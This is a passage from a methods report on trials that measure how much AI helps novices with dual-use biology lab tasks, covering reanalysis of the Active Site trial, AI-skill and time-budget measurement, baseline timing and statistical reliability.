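In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published a reanalysis of the Active Site trial that shows why skill with AI may have mattered. They studied a part of the molecular cloning task that needs no laboratory work. Participants had to choose the right pieces from 17 DNA fragments and pick a suitable method for joining them. The researchers expected AI to be good at this if participants gave it enough context.

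In the trial's original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested any materials had requested the correct ones, so this step seemed to have stopped very few of them. Because only 12 went on to succeed at the task, most appeared to have failed for lack of hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, with the correct ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues went through participants' laboratory notebooks to see which fragments each person had used in their last attempt:

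| Stage reached in the AI arm | Participants |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 |

Twenty-seven people had used the wrong fragments, and four more had the right fragments but the wrong method, which left only 29 with an approach that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 is 41%, compared with 21% among the 56 in the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people with the wrong fragments would have failed at the bench anyway. If they were also clumsier, 41% is too high an estimate for the whole group.

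In the AI arm, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials ended with a plan that could not succeed. Because these counts cover only the AI arm, they don't show whether AI led people to the wrong fragments more often than a web search would have. Twelve people in the AI arm succeeded at cloning, against 14 in the internet-only arm.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. When an attempt failed as a result, the participant may have left out information the model needed, or the model may have made a mistake despite having it. In either case, the participant also failed to catch the error. Supplying information and catching errors are different skills, so a team that codes its transcripts should record for each important decision whether the participant supplied the necessary information, whether the advice was right and whether the participant followed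 it. These codes give direct estimates of a and c in the formula. Because the estimates come only from the AI arm, they are best used to check whether a pre-trial test predicted them.

### Will prompting skill matter less?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. If a model can correctly interpret a badly worded question, skill at writing good questions matters less.

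Suppose a practised user of a 2025 model gets correct advice 80% of the time and fixes half of the errors, while a newcomer gets correct advice 50% of the time and fixes a tenth of them. The practised user completes 90% of steps and the newcomer 55%. A newer model raises the share of correct advice to 97% for the practised user and 90% for the newcomer. They now complete 98.5% and 91% of steps, so the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 7.5.

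On a long project, however, the same improvement can widen the gap. If ten steps in a row must succeed, the practised user's chance of finishing rises from 35% to 86%, while the newcomer's rises from 0.3% to 39%. The gap grows from about 35 points to 47, even though prompting skill matters much less on each step. Prompting skill is therefore likely to lose importance first in trials of short tasks, and that finding may not hold in an eight-week trial.

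The evidence for the trend is also limited because it comes from one trial's transcripts. A newer model's answers to old prompts don't show what would happen if novices used that model in the lab, since people who got better answers early on would ask different questions later.

New kinds of AI tool may require new skills. An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself instead of only answering questions. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, agents can increasingly execute some biological design workflows autonomously, and experts can use them to test far more designs than before. Newcomers may gain a lot from agents because agents need less guidance, or practised users may gain more because they know which tasks to hand over and how to check the results. Researchers can't find out which is true if they record only participants' chatbot use.

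### A dated, task-based record

Any measure of AI skill needs a date, because knowledge of how to use AI well becomes outdated quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that the effect had largely disappeared, and another 34% had weakened. One of them, from a 2023 study, was that 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, but recent models rarely invent citations. A quiz that gave a point for knowing that chatbots often invent citations would have identified well-informed users in 2023, but by late 2026 it would reward people whose knowledge was three years old.

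The form below asks mostly about recent behaviour. It should carry the date on which the participant filled it in.

| Item | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | In the past three months, how often have you used an AI tool? | Never; less than once a week; 1–3 days a week; 4 or more days a week |
| Start | When did you first use AI at least once a week? | Month and year, or never |
| Tools | Which AI products have you used in the past three months? | Product names, with the model and whether you paid, if known |
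| Tasks | In that time, how often has AI helped you follow a practical procedure, find a fault from a photo or file, or analyse data? | For each: 0; 1–2; 3–10; more than 10 times |
| Agents | What is the longest job you have handed to an AI agent? | None; under 10 minutes; 10–60 minutes; more than an hour |
| Checking | When you last relied on an AI answer for something important, how did you check it? | I didn't; asked an AI again; used another source; tested it myself |

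Three levels are enough for most analyses. A "newcomer" never uses AI or uses it less than once a week. A "chat user" uses it at least weekly but has never given an agent a job of ten minutes or more. An "agent user" uses it at least weekly and has given an agent a job of that length. People who write attacker profiles can reason about these levels more easily than about a score on an attitude scale.

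The two invented participants from the previous section show why recording frequency of use isn't enough. The biology student has used a free chatbot nearly every day since 2023, mostly to revise for exams, and has never used an agent. The accountant started in 2026 and uses AI only two days a week, but gives an agent hour-long jobs reconciling accounts and then checks the totals. Frequency alone would rank the student higher, but this form records the student as a chat user and the accountant as an agent user who regularly checks its work.

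These levels still describe what people have done rather than how well they do it. A practical test of 15 to 30 minutes can measure skill directly. All participants should take it with the same model, before randomization and before any AI course.

In the first half, participants might have ten minutes to find out why a washing machine has stopped working, using an AI, a photograph of the control panel and a two-page service record. Staff score whether the diagnosis is right and whether the participant gave the AI the photograph and the record. Before using the task, staff should try it themselves with a single careless prompt. If the AI still solves it, the task is too easy to measure prompting skill.

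In the second half, participants compare six saved AI answers about the machine with its manual and mark the three that contain errors. Because the manual contains everything they need, this measures the habit of checking more than it measures knowledge of washing machines. It can be scored the same way as the subject-knowledge test.

A trial that uses agents should let participants use one in the first half. It could also show them the log of a finished agent job that contains a mistake and ask them to find the step where the job went wrong.

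Comparing scores between years is difficult because the models keep changing. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the team could no longer use the earlier version. To keep scores comparable, a team can save a copy of an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers indefinitely, and have participants solve one problem with it in every trial. Participants should solve another problem with the model that the AI arm will use, since skill with an old model may be a poor predictor of skill with a new one.

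The team should then publish the average score for participants at each level of familiarity on the form. If newcomers and agent users do equally well with the trial's model, an analyst has less reason to worry about attackers' prompting skill, at least for short tasks with that model.

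## Recording time budgets and time used

A participant's laboratory experience and AI skill are already fixed when a trial begins, but the research team decides how much time everyone gets. The time a participant could give to such a project (time available) varies from person to person and is a trait, like education. The time they spend during the trial (time used) also varies, but it is partly an outcome of the trial, because someone who makes no progress may stop coming, and AI can affect whether they make progress.

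An attacker profile might describe someone with ten free hours a week for a year, or forty hours a week for two months. To apply a trial's results to either person, an analyst needs to know how much time the trial allowed and how successes accumulated over that time.

### Four quantities to record

"Eight weeks" or "13 hours" is too vague a description of a trial's length. A team should report four quantities:

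- hours allowed, the most that the rules let anyone work
- calendar span, the time from the first opportunity to work to the last
- hours worked, the time each person actually spent
- outside work, any reading, planning or practice between sessions

Here they are for the Active Site trial and for the computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio:

| Quantity | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
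|---|---|---|
| Hours allowed | 156 (39 sessions of four hours) | 1.5 to 13 per task |
| Calendar span | Eight weeks | Two months for the written questions as a whole |
| Hours worked | About 148 on average, judging by attendance | Timed by each participant, without breaks |
| Outside work | Banned | No published figure |

The Active Site figure for hours worked is an estimate. Hong and colleagues report that participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and that 128 of the 153 attended at least 35. But a session counted as attended if the participant was there for 90% of it, so 35 sessions could mean as little as 126 hours. Attendance also doesn't measure the time spent on each task, because participants worked on several at once.

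The hours allowed can differ between tasks in the same trial. Active Site did not release its RNA measurement task until session 23, which left 17 sessions, or 68 hours. An analyst who assumed that participants had 156 hours for that task would overestimate the time available by more than a factor of two.

Calendar span matters separately from hours worked because some steps involve waiting. Cells take days to grow, and participants in the cloning task could wait up to 24 hours for a laboratory to read their DNA. A failed attempt could therefore delay a participant by a day even if it took only two hours of work. Someone who worked 156 hours in four weeks would have had time for fewer attempts than someone who spread the same hours over eight.

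Active Site's ban on outside study makes participants' hours easier to count but less comparable to an attacker's. An attacker with 156 hours in a laboratory could do the background reading at home, while participants had to do it during sessions. The team also can't be sure everyone followed the ban. In the exit survey, four people in the internet-only arm admitted using AI at some point, but the published question didn't cover ordinary reading at home. A team that bans outside work should still ask about it and assure participants that an honest answer won't affect their pay.

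The 13-hour limit in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* applied to one long virology exercise, with two hours to read a scientific paper and up to 11 hours for six subtasks. The full 13 hours is slightly longer than three Active Site sessions. Most of the multiple-choice questions had a 90-minute limit. Participants paused their timers during breaks and could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check, so this study could measure hours worked much more precisely than an attendance register would.

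### Why uplift depends on when it is read

In the Active Site cell culture task, the median time was 31 days (roughly 90 scheduled hours) with AI and 45 days (roughly 130 scheduled hours) without it. The final success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it. For the same participants, AI and task, an analyst will find a different uplift on day 20, day 31 and the last day.

The medians are 14 days apart, but the earlier estimate was that AI brought success forward by about six days. The six-day figure is an average over all participants, counting those who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days of laboratory work. The medians compare only the day by which half of each arm had succeeded. The internet-only arm barely reached that point, so its median is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that starts at 35 days and has no upper limit.

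The six-day figure can also be turned into an average uplift. Let F₁(t) and F₀(t) be the shares of the AI and internet-only arms that have succeeded by day t, and let T be the length of the period. Then:

**average of F₁(t) − F₀(t) over the period = (average days without AI − average days with AI) / T**

For cell culture this is 6.02 / 53.18, or about 11 percentage points. It is the uplift that an analyst would find, on average, by stopping the clock on a randomly chosen day. The same calculation for all five tasks gives:

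| Task | Period (days) | Average uplift over the period | Uplift at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 53 | 6.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Cell culture | 53 | 11.3 points | 13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | −0.9 points | −2.8 points |
| Virus production | 39 | 3.6 points | 6.3 points |
| RNA measurement | 23 | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |

In pipetting, the average uplift is higher than the final uplift, as would be expected if AI mostly helped people succeed sooner and most of the other arm caught up later. In cell culture and virus production, the final uplift is higher than the average.

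These comparisons are rough. The 95% interval around the average excludes zero only for cell culture, where it runs from about 2 to 21 points. The two columns also treat dropouts differently. Hong and colleagues count dropouts as failures in the final rates, but their time analysis assumes that dropouts would have done as well as similar people who stayed.

AI can help people succeed sooner without raising the final success rate, if those people would have succeeded anyway. If instead the early work is equally slow for everyone and AI helps mainly with later problems, only people with long time budgets benefit. The results of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* are closer to this second pattern. On most of its benchmarks, the scores of participants with AI kept improving from one half-hourly check to the next, while the scores of those without it hardly moved. A shorter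 time limit would probably have produced a smaller uplift.

Comparing completion times only among people who finished can be misleading if AI changes who finishes. If AI enables slow workers to finish who would otherwise have failed, their late finishes raise the AI arm's average time. AI can then seem to slow people down even though it helped more of them succeed. The problem is small when nearly everyone finishes, as in *SkillLens* (2026), a small test of a tool for improving AI agents' skills. Nine out of ten people in each group finished, in a median of 26 minutes with the tool and 32 without.

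### Cutting results at a shorter budget

If a team publishes when each person succeeded, an analyst can work out what the results would have been on any earlier day. Suppose an invented trial has ten people in each arm and the same 39 four-hour sessions as Active Site's:

| Arm | Session in which each person succeeded | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only | 19, 22, 26, 29, 33, 37 | 4 people |
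| AI | 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 30 | 4 people |

An analyst interested in attackers with 80 hours counts the successes up to session 20. There is one in the internet-only arm and four in the AI arm. Repeating this for other budgets gives:

| Time budget | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (20 sessions) | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| 120 hours (30 sessions) | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
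| 156 hours (39 sessions) | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Someone who saw only the final rates would conclude that the AI was useless, even though it quadrupled success among people with 80 hours.

Hong and colleagues published curves of success over time for each arm, from which readers can estimate the uplift on any day. Readers can't do this for subgroups, such as people with some cell culture experience, because the paper links to the analysis plan and code but not to records for each participant. Such records evidently exist, since Rodriguez and colleagues used the study's metadata to reconstruct participants' timelines.

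A useful public file would have one row for each participant and task, with:

- the arm and the person's bands for experience, education and AI familiarity
- the session and date on which the task opened
- the session and date on which the person reached each step
- hours worked up to that point
- why the person stopped (succeeded, gave up, ran out of time or left the study)

Recording the steps each participant completes is important for short time budgets, because few people will finish the whole task in that time. Active Site tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them, although it did worse than the internet-only arm on the core sequence as a whole. Exact dates could help identify a participant, so a public file can count days from the start of the trial instead.

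Cutting the results to match a part-time attacker's hours does not also match the attacker's calendar time. In the invented trial, the first 20 sessions take 80 hours over four weeks. An attacker working ten hours a week needs eight weeks to reach 80 hours, which leaves more time for cells to grow and for reading between sessions. The results at 20 sessions therefore reflect half the calendar time this attacker has, and the results at the full eight weeks reflect almost twice the hours. If more hours or more calendar time never lowers the success rate, this attacker's rate should lie between those two results, which is 10% to 60% without AI and 40% to 60% with it. The uplift could then be anywhere from −20 to 50 percentage points. A team that cares about part-time attackers should therefore put some participants in each arm on a part-time schedule.

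The AI may also change during the trial. METR counts four frontier models that came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants in the AI arm got GPT-5 from session 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 from session 35. If more of them succeeded late in the trial, the cause could be extra time, better models, or both. Analyzing only the first 27 sessions doesn't separate these causes, because it excludes the last 12 sessions along with the newer models. The team should record which models were available in each session, or keep them fixed.

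People also pace themselves. A participant who knows they have eight weeks may spend the first one reading, while someone with a four-week deadline would start sooner. The first four weeks of a longer trial will therefore tend to understate what people would achieve in a four-week trial. An analyst must also check when each task opened. In the Active Site trial, nobody had been allowed to start measuring RNA by session 20, so results cut off at that session would show no successes on that task in either arm.

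### Why the data stop on the last day

An analyst can count how many participants had succeeded by any earlier point in a trial, but needs a model to estimate how many would have succeeded with more time, because nobody observed what the remaining participants would have done next. Suppose 60 out of 100 people have succeeded after eight weeks, and in each of the last few weeks about a tenth of those still trying succeeded. If that rate continued for another eight weeks, 57% of the remaining 40 would succeed, bringing the total to 83%. The data fit equally well with the assumption that the easy successes are over and none of the last 40 would ever succeed, in which case the total would stay at 60%.

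This uncertainty affects the Active Site results. The internet-only arm reached its cell culture median about eight days before the end and was still adding successes after that. With more time, the uplift could have fallen to zero if everybody in both arms eventually succeeded, stayed at 13.6 points if nobody else did, or grown if only the AI arm kept improving. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need to run longer so that participants have enough time to finish.

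Recording why people stopped makes these assumptions less arbitrary. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people fixing database queries, separates attempts that ran out of time from those that people abandoned:

| Outcome | Search only | AI and search |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 5 of 16 (31%) | 32 of 43 (74%) |
| Ran out of time | 6 of 16 (38%) | 8 of 43 (19%) |
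| Abandoned | 5 of 16 (31%) | 3 of 43 (7%) |

Completion was 43 percentage points higher with AI. If everyone who ran out of time would have finished with a longer limit, completion would be 69% without AI and 93% with it, a difference of 24 points. Readers can calculate this only because there are separate counts for running out of time and giving up. The calculation assumes that nobody who gave up would have tried again. The numbers are also small, and completing a query did not mean getting it right, since only one of the five queries completed without AI was correct.

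### Attendance and persistence are not baseline traits

Determined attackers might persist longer than most volunteers, so an analyst may want to know the uplift among persistent participants. The arm a participant is in partly determines their attendance, as it does their AI usage during the trial, so attendance is a convenient but flawed measure of persistence.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with arithmetic problems that people could skip without penalty. In the first experiment, one group could use GPT-5 for 12 problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. While they had the AI, they skipped fewer problems than the control group. After losing it, they skipped 20% of problems, compared with 11% in the control group. A second experiment found a smaller difference after the AI was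 removed (10% against 7%), which could easily be chance. These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they are weak evidence about an eight-week trial. But they suggest that how persistent a person looks can depend on whether they have access to AI.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues selected participants by something that AI affects. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The remaining control participants were therefore probably better at arithmetic, and they went on to solve 74% of the final problems, compared with 57% in the AI group.

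In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave participants a short test before anyone had AI. They excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other, and the gap on the final problems fell from 17 points to 6. They also changed other parts of the design, so the exclusion rule may not explain the whole reduction.

The Active Site trial has a result that could mislead in a similar way. Hong and colleagues report separate results for the 128 people who met the trial's attendance standard, 64 in each arm. In this group, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without. This uplift of 17 percentage points is statistically significant, and compares with 14 points among all participants.

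The 17-point figure is not a reliable estimate of the uplift for committed people. The arms lost similar numbers (13 with AI and 12 without), but they may have lost different kinds of people. Perhaps AI kept some struggling participants going who would have dropped out without it. Part of the increase is also arithmetic. Only two of the people left out in each arm had succeeded at cell culture, so removing them raises both success rates and widens the gap. The rules also let someone with low attendance into this group if they had already completed all five tasks, so membership depends partly on success.

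The main estimate should therefore include everyone the team randomized. To study persistence, a team can measure it beforehand, for instance by giving people a few hard puzzles without AI and recording how long they try before skipping one. A ten-minute puzzle may not predict persistence over eight weeks, but the team can check this by comparing puzzle results with attendance within each arm.

### What to ask beforehand

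Before assigning participants to arms, the team should ask how much time they have in their ordinary lives. The team also needs to ask whether they can attend the sessions, but this won't show how participants differ, because everyone who enrols will say yes.

| Item | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | If you weren't in this study, how many hours a week could you give to an unpaid project you cared about? | 0–5; 6–10; 11–20; 21–40; more than 40 |
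| Duration | For how many weeks could you keep that up? | Under 4; 4–8; 9–26; 27–52; more than 52 |
| Pattern | When would you do most of the work? | Evenings and weekends; some weekdays; most weekdays |
| Commitments | How many hours a week do you spend on paid work, study and caring for others? | A number for each |
| Pay | Would you take part if we only covered your expenses? | Yes; for some sessions; no |

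The first two questions form the core of the record. Suppose the biology student from the earlier examples has 30 hours a week for a ten-week summer, while the accountant has eight hours a week, on evenings and weekends, for a year. The accountant has more time in total, about 416 hours to the student's 300. But Active Site held its sessions on weekday mornings and afternoons and required people to be available throughout, so its timetable would have suited the student and excluded the accountant.

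Pay can keep people working who would otherwise give up. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, which may help explain its high attendance. Scale AI and SecureBio paid $50 an hour for coding tasks and $28 for the others. A team should publish its rates and any bonuses, since 37 sessions of paid attendance are poor evidence of how long the same people would persist without pay. Answers to the hypothetical question about pay are weak evidence too, but a team can at least use them to identify people who took part mainly for the money.

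If everyone gets the same sessions, participants' weekly free time may have little direct effect on the uplift. Recording it is mainly useful for showing which kinds of people the timetable left out and for helping to explain who drops out. To account for an attacker's time budget, the analyst will rely more on the dated record of each participant's progress.

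## Timing the measurements and checking their accuracy

Analysts can only trust a trait as a possible effect modifier if the AI could not have changed the answer, so a team should finish measuring before participants learn their arm. A workable order is:

1. Screen applicants with the few questions that the entry rules need.
2. Confirm who has a place, then have those people fill in the trait forms and take any tests.
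3. Give the AI course, if there is one.
4. Repeat any measure that the course could have changed, such as the practical test of AI use.
5. Randomize, then tell participants their arms.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets almost the same deadline. It recommends that teams time-stamp baseline data and collect it either before randomization or before anyone discloses the assignments. The second option suits a team that has to assign participants to arms early, perhaps to book laboratory space, because the team can keep the assignments sealed until it has collected all the baseline data.

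Measuring traits first also lets the team use them when it randomizes. For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend blocked randomization within levels of AI literacy and expertise. In this method, the team assigns people at each level in small batches that split evenly between the arms. Active Site balanced its arms only on whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, for logistical reasons. Blocking by degree would have prevented the chance imbalance in bachelor's degrees between its arms.

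### How a late measurement creates a false effect modifier

Suppose a trial asks about attitudes to AI a week after work begins, and the AI doesn't affect anyone's success. Each arm has 50 strong participants, who succeed 70% of the time, and 50 weak ones, who succeed 30% of the time. In the internet-only arm, 30 strong and 30 weak participants like AI. The same numbers liked AI in the AI arm at the start, but 20 of those weak participants no longer like it after a frustrating week.

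| Attitude after a week | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes AI | 30 of 60 succeed (50%) | 24 of 40 succeed (60%) | 10 points |
| Doesn't like AI | 20 of 40 succeed (50%) | 26 of 60 succeed (43%) | −7 points |

The AI only moved some weak participants from the first row to the second, but an analyst would wrongly conclude that it helps enthusiasts and harms sceptics.

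Comparing attitudes between the arms won't always reveal the problem. Suppose the 20 strong participants in the AI arm who disliked AI had also come to like it. Both arms would then have 60 enthusiasts and look balanced, but the apparent uplift would be 13 points for enthusiasts and −20 points for everyone else.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show this with real data. They had 1,234 people read about a judge, and told some of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. On average, this news lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by their answers to a question, asked after the treatment, about how close the judge's politics were to their own. The news now appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among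 people who felt politically close to her, and to lower it by 0.46 points among the rest. It had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the group that received the news than in the group that didn't.

Researchers often make the mistake of controlling for, or selecting people by, something that the treatment could have affected. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of the 75 experiments they reviewed from three leading political science journals.

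### What Active Site measured late

Active Site collected its "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, when participants had already had four sessions (16 hours) in their assigned arms. It gave the reasoning test at the end of the study. How much this matters depends on the measure:

| Measure | How the arm could change the answer | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Education and age | Hardly at all | Very low |
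| Past laboratory work | Recent practice could colour memories of earlier practice | Low, but higher for pipetting |
| Past AI use | People in the AI arm might count the past week | Moderate |
| Self-efficacy | Early success or failure affects confidence | Moderate |
| Attitudes to AI | The AI arm had just spent days using it | High |
| Reasoning | Tiredness or discouragement could reduce effort, and leavers have no score | Moderate |

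Past laboratory work is fairly safe to ask about after a trial has started, because the facts don't change, even if people remember them differently. Pipetting is the most likely exception, because someone who has just learned how hard it is to pipette accurately may think less of the pipetting they did at school. More than half of each arm had passed the trial's pipetting task by the fifth session, and the AI arm had tended to pass sooner.

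Attitudes are much less safe. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms' scores on the acceptance scale, but their figures are consistent with an average in the AI arm from about 0.26 points lower to 0.16 points higher. That is a wide range on a scale where people typically differ by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Even if the averages were identical, there could be changes in who likes AI, as the invented example shows.

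The published subgroup analyses did not use attitudes, so the late survey did them limited harm. They did use the number of YouTube searches participants made during the trial. Hong and colleagues found no sign that these searches changed the uplift in cell culture, but the AI arm made fewer internet searches overall. People who searched YouTube heavily despite having AI may differ from people who did so without it, so this result is weak evidence either way.

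Participants took the reasoning test after they knew how their experiments had gone, and someone who had failed for eight weeks might not have tried very hard at abstract puzzles. Reasoning scores were the clearest predictor in the trial. Each additional standard deviation was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). Reasoning ability is fairly stable, so this relationship is probably real, but the late test may have exaggerated it.

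Late measurement also missed people, and only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test. Hong and colleagues don't say how the missing 26 divided between the arms, but 25 people fell short of the attendance standard, so most of the 26 had probably left or stopped coming regularly. Only four of those 25 succeeded at cell culture, so the reasoning analysis probably leaves out many of the failures. The surveys missed fewer people. Two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours, before any survey could reach them. Five participants have no education data, and all five are among the 25 with poor attendance, so anyone studying who drops out has almost no information about a fifth of that group.

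An earlier survey would have been easy to arrange. All 153 participants took the four-hour AI course before Active Site randomized them in a single batch, so a short form at the start of the course would have covered everyone.

### Can asking first change the result?

Asking early has its own risk, priming, in which a question changes how people respond to the treatment. For example, asking participants how they check AI answers might prompt them to check more carefully, which would raise uplift in the AI arm.

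Blackwell, Brown and colleagues analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023). They describe two recent studies that found little priming. In one, the estimated effects were similar whether participants answered the questions just before the experiment or in an earlier survey. Blackwell and colleagues caution against assuming that this holds everywhere, since other research has found priming effects that last for weeks.

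Those experiments mostly measured opinions, which a question can change more easily than success at growing cells, so priming is probably the smaller danger in a long laboratory trial. A team can reduce it further by asking the questions a week or more before work starts.

A team worried that a question may change behaviour can randomize when participants answer it, which Blackwell and colleagues call the randomized placement design. Half the participants answer the question about checking beforehand and half answer it at the end. If the AI arm does better among those who answered beforehand, the question itself may have helped. The late answers are poor data on the trait, so the team should keep this method for questions that seem likely to change behaviour.

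### Who gains from a wrong answer

Active Site's entry rule gave applicants a reason to understate their experience, while a trial that pays well for PhD-level biologists gives applicants a reason to overstate it. Hong and colleagues report that everyone met the entry criteria, but don't describe a check on past experience. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't describe one either for the ten Los Alamos employees in their pilot, although staff who volunteered at their own workplace probably had less reason to hide what they knew.

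False answers in either direction make groups look more alike. Suppose AI adds 25 percentage points for experienced people and 5 for novices, a difference of 20. If 20% of the "experienced" group are really novices, and 10% of the "novices" are secretly experienced, the trial will measure about 21 points for the first group and 7 for the second. In general, if the mislabelled share of each group is a and b, and the mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their true group and equally common in both arms:

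**apparent difference = true difference × (1 − a − b)**

Here that is 20 × 0.7 = 14 points. The trial has lost almost a third of the difference.

No single check catches every kind of false answer:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Academic transcript | Invented degrees, and practical courses that a supposed novice left out | Jobs and self-teaching |
| Confirmation from a supervisor | Exaggerated experience | Hidden experience, since the applicant won't name the supervisor |
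| The same question asked twice | Guesses and careless answers | Consistent lies |
| An invented technique in the list | People who tick everything | Careful exaggeration |
| Short work-sample test | Exaggerated skill | Deliberately poor performance |

For an expert trial, the team should check transcripts and call supervisors before offering places. It should also supervise any test, because applicants can use AI to pass an online one. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI tools can hide the fact that a participant is unqualified.

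Faking is harder to prevent in novice trials, since anyone can pipette badly on purpose. The best approach is to remove the reason to lie, so the detailed forms come after the team has confirmed people's places. The team should promise that nothing on the form will lose anyone their place or pay, and offer a small bonus for accuracy on the work-sample test. Someone who then reports six months of cell culture experience stays in the trial and in the main estimate. Analysts can also report the results without such people, which doesn't bias the comparison because they gave their answers before randomization.

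### What random error costs

Even honest, careful people give slightly different answers on different days. Reliability is the share of the variation in recorded answers that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. A team can estimate it by asking a pilot group the same questions a week or two apart and correlating the answers. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this kind of pilot. The estimate will be rough. With 40 people, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.83.

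Suppose each extra point on an experience scale really adds 5 percentage points to uplift. If the scale's reliability is 0.7, an analyst will estimate, on average, that each point adds only 3.5. This happens because many of the people with the highest recorded scores overestimated their experience, so their true scores are closer to average than their recorded ones.

| Reliability | Size of slope per raw unit | Size of slope per standard deviation of recorded scores | Extra participants needed |
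|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% of true size | 95% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 89% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 100% |

Random error that shrinks a slope to 70% of its size increases the sample needed to detect it by 43% (1/0.7). The smaller slope alone would double the sample, since 1/0.7² is about 2, but the error also spreads out the recorded scores, which makes a slope easier to estimate. The third column applies to effects reported per standard deviation, such as the subgroup effects in Hong and colleagues, although it is only approximate for odds ratios.

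Asking twice and averaging the answers is an easy way to make a measure more reliable. It raises a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.82, which cuts the extra sample needed to offset measurement error from 43% to 21%. A trial that would need 150 people with a perfect measure needs about 214 with one set of answers and 182 with two.

Low reliability also limits how strongly a form's scores can correlate with a test's. If the form has a reliability of 0.7 and the test 0.8, their expected correlation is at most √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75, even if both measure exactly the same skill. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.67.

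All of this assumes the errors are random. A participant who gives the same false answer twice will look perfectly reliable. If confident people both exaggerate their experience and trust AI too readily, their exaggeration could make experience seem to reduce uplift when it doesn't.

### Why to keep the raw values

Dividing a measure into bands has a similar cost, because it treats everyone in a band as identical. If scores follow a bell curve and uplift changes steadily with the trait, the cost of equal-sized bands is roughly:

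| Bands | Information kept | Extra participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (split at the median) | 64% | 57% |
| 3 | 79% | 26% |
| 5 | 90% | 12% |

The two losses multiply, so splitting a measure with a reliability of 0.7 at its median keeps 45% of the information. The trial that needed 150 people would then need about 336.

Bands are still useful for describing results and for comparing participants with an attacker profile, which will rarely be more precise. But storing only coarse bands is a mistake. If a team records only "above 80 hours" or "below 80 hours", nobody can later use a profile that divides attackers at 400 hours. Fine bands leave more options because anyone can merge them later.

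The team should therefore keep exact test scores, dates and numbers of courses. Few people recall their laboratory hours exactly, so for those the team should keep the band the participant ticked, out of the six on the form. If exact values could identify someone, the team can publish bands instead and share the exact values only with researchers who agree to protect them.

### Recording missing answers

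A blank cell could mean several things, so each one needs its own code:

- the person left before the question came up
- the person saw the question and skipped it
- the person preferred not to answer
- the person didn't know
- the question didn't apply
- the form or software failed

Hong and colleagues' education table counts people who preferred not to answer (one in each arm) separately from those whose data are missing (three in the internet-only arm and two in the AI arm). An online form can go further by requiring a response to every question and including "prefer not to answer" and "don't know" as options.

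People with missing trait data should stay in the main estimate, which requires only their arm and their result. For results by trait, the analyst can try every possible value for the missing answers. Suppose 12 of 20 experienced people succeed in the AI arm and 8 of 20 in the internet-only arm, an uplift of 20 points. Two more people in the AI arm, one of whom succeeded, left the experience question blank. The uplift is 22 points if only the successful one was experienced, and 17 if only the unsuccessful one was. The missing answers change the estimate little here, but they could change it a lot if 26 people had missing data, as in Active Site's reasoning test.

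When too many answers are missing for this check to be informative, the analyst can predict them from each person's other answers. Repeating the prediction many times with some random variation is best, so that the margin of error reflects the uncertainty in the predicted answers. The predictions will be poor if people left a question blank because of the answer itself, for example if those with the most laboratory experience were the least willing to disclose it. A work-sample score from before randomization can help, since it gives the analyst some evidence about people who won't describe their experience.

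## Testing whether a trait changes the uplift

Measured uplift will almost always differ a little between two groups of participants, even if the trait that separates them has no effect on uplift. Analysts use an interaction test to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

### How an interaction test works

Take an invented trial with 100 experienced participants and 100 beginners, half of each in the AI arm:

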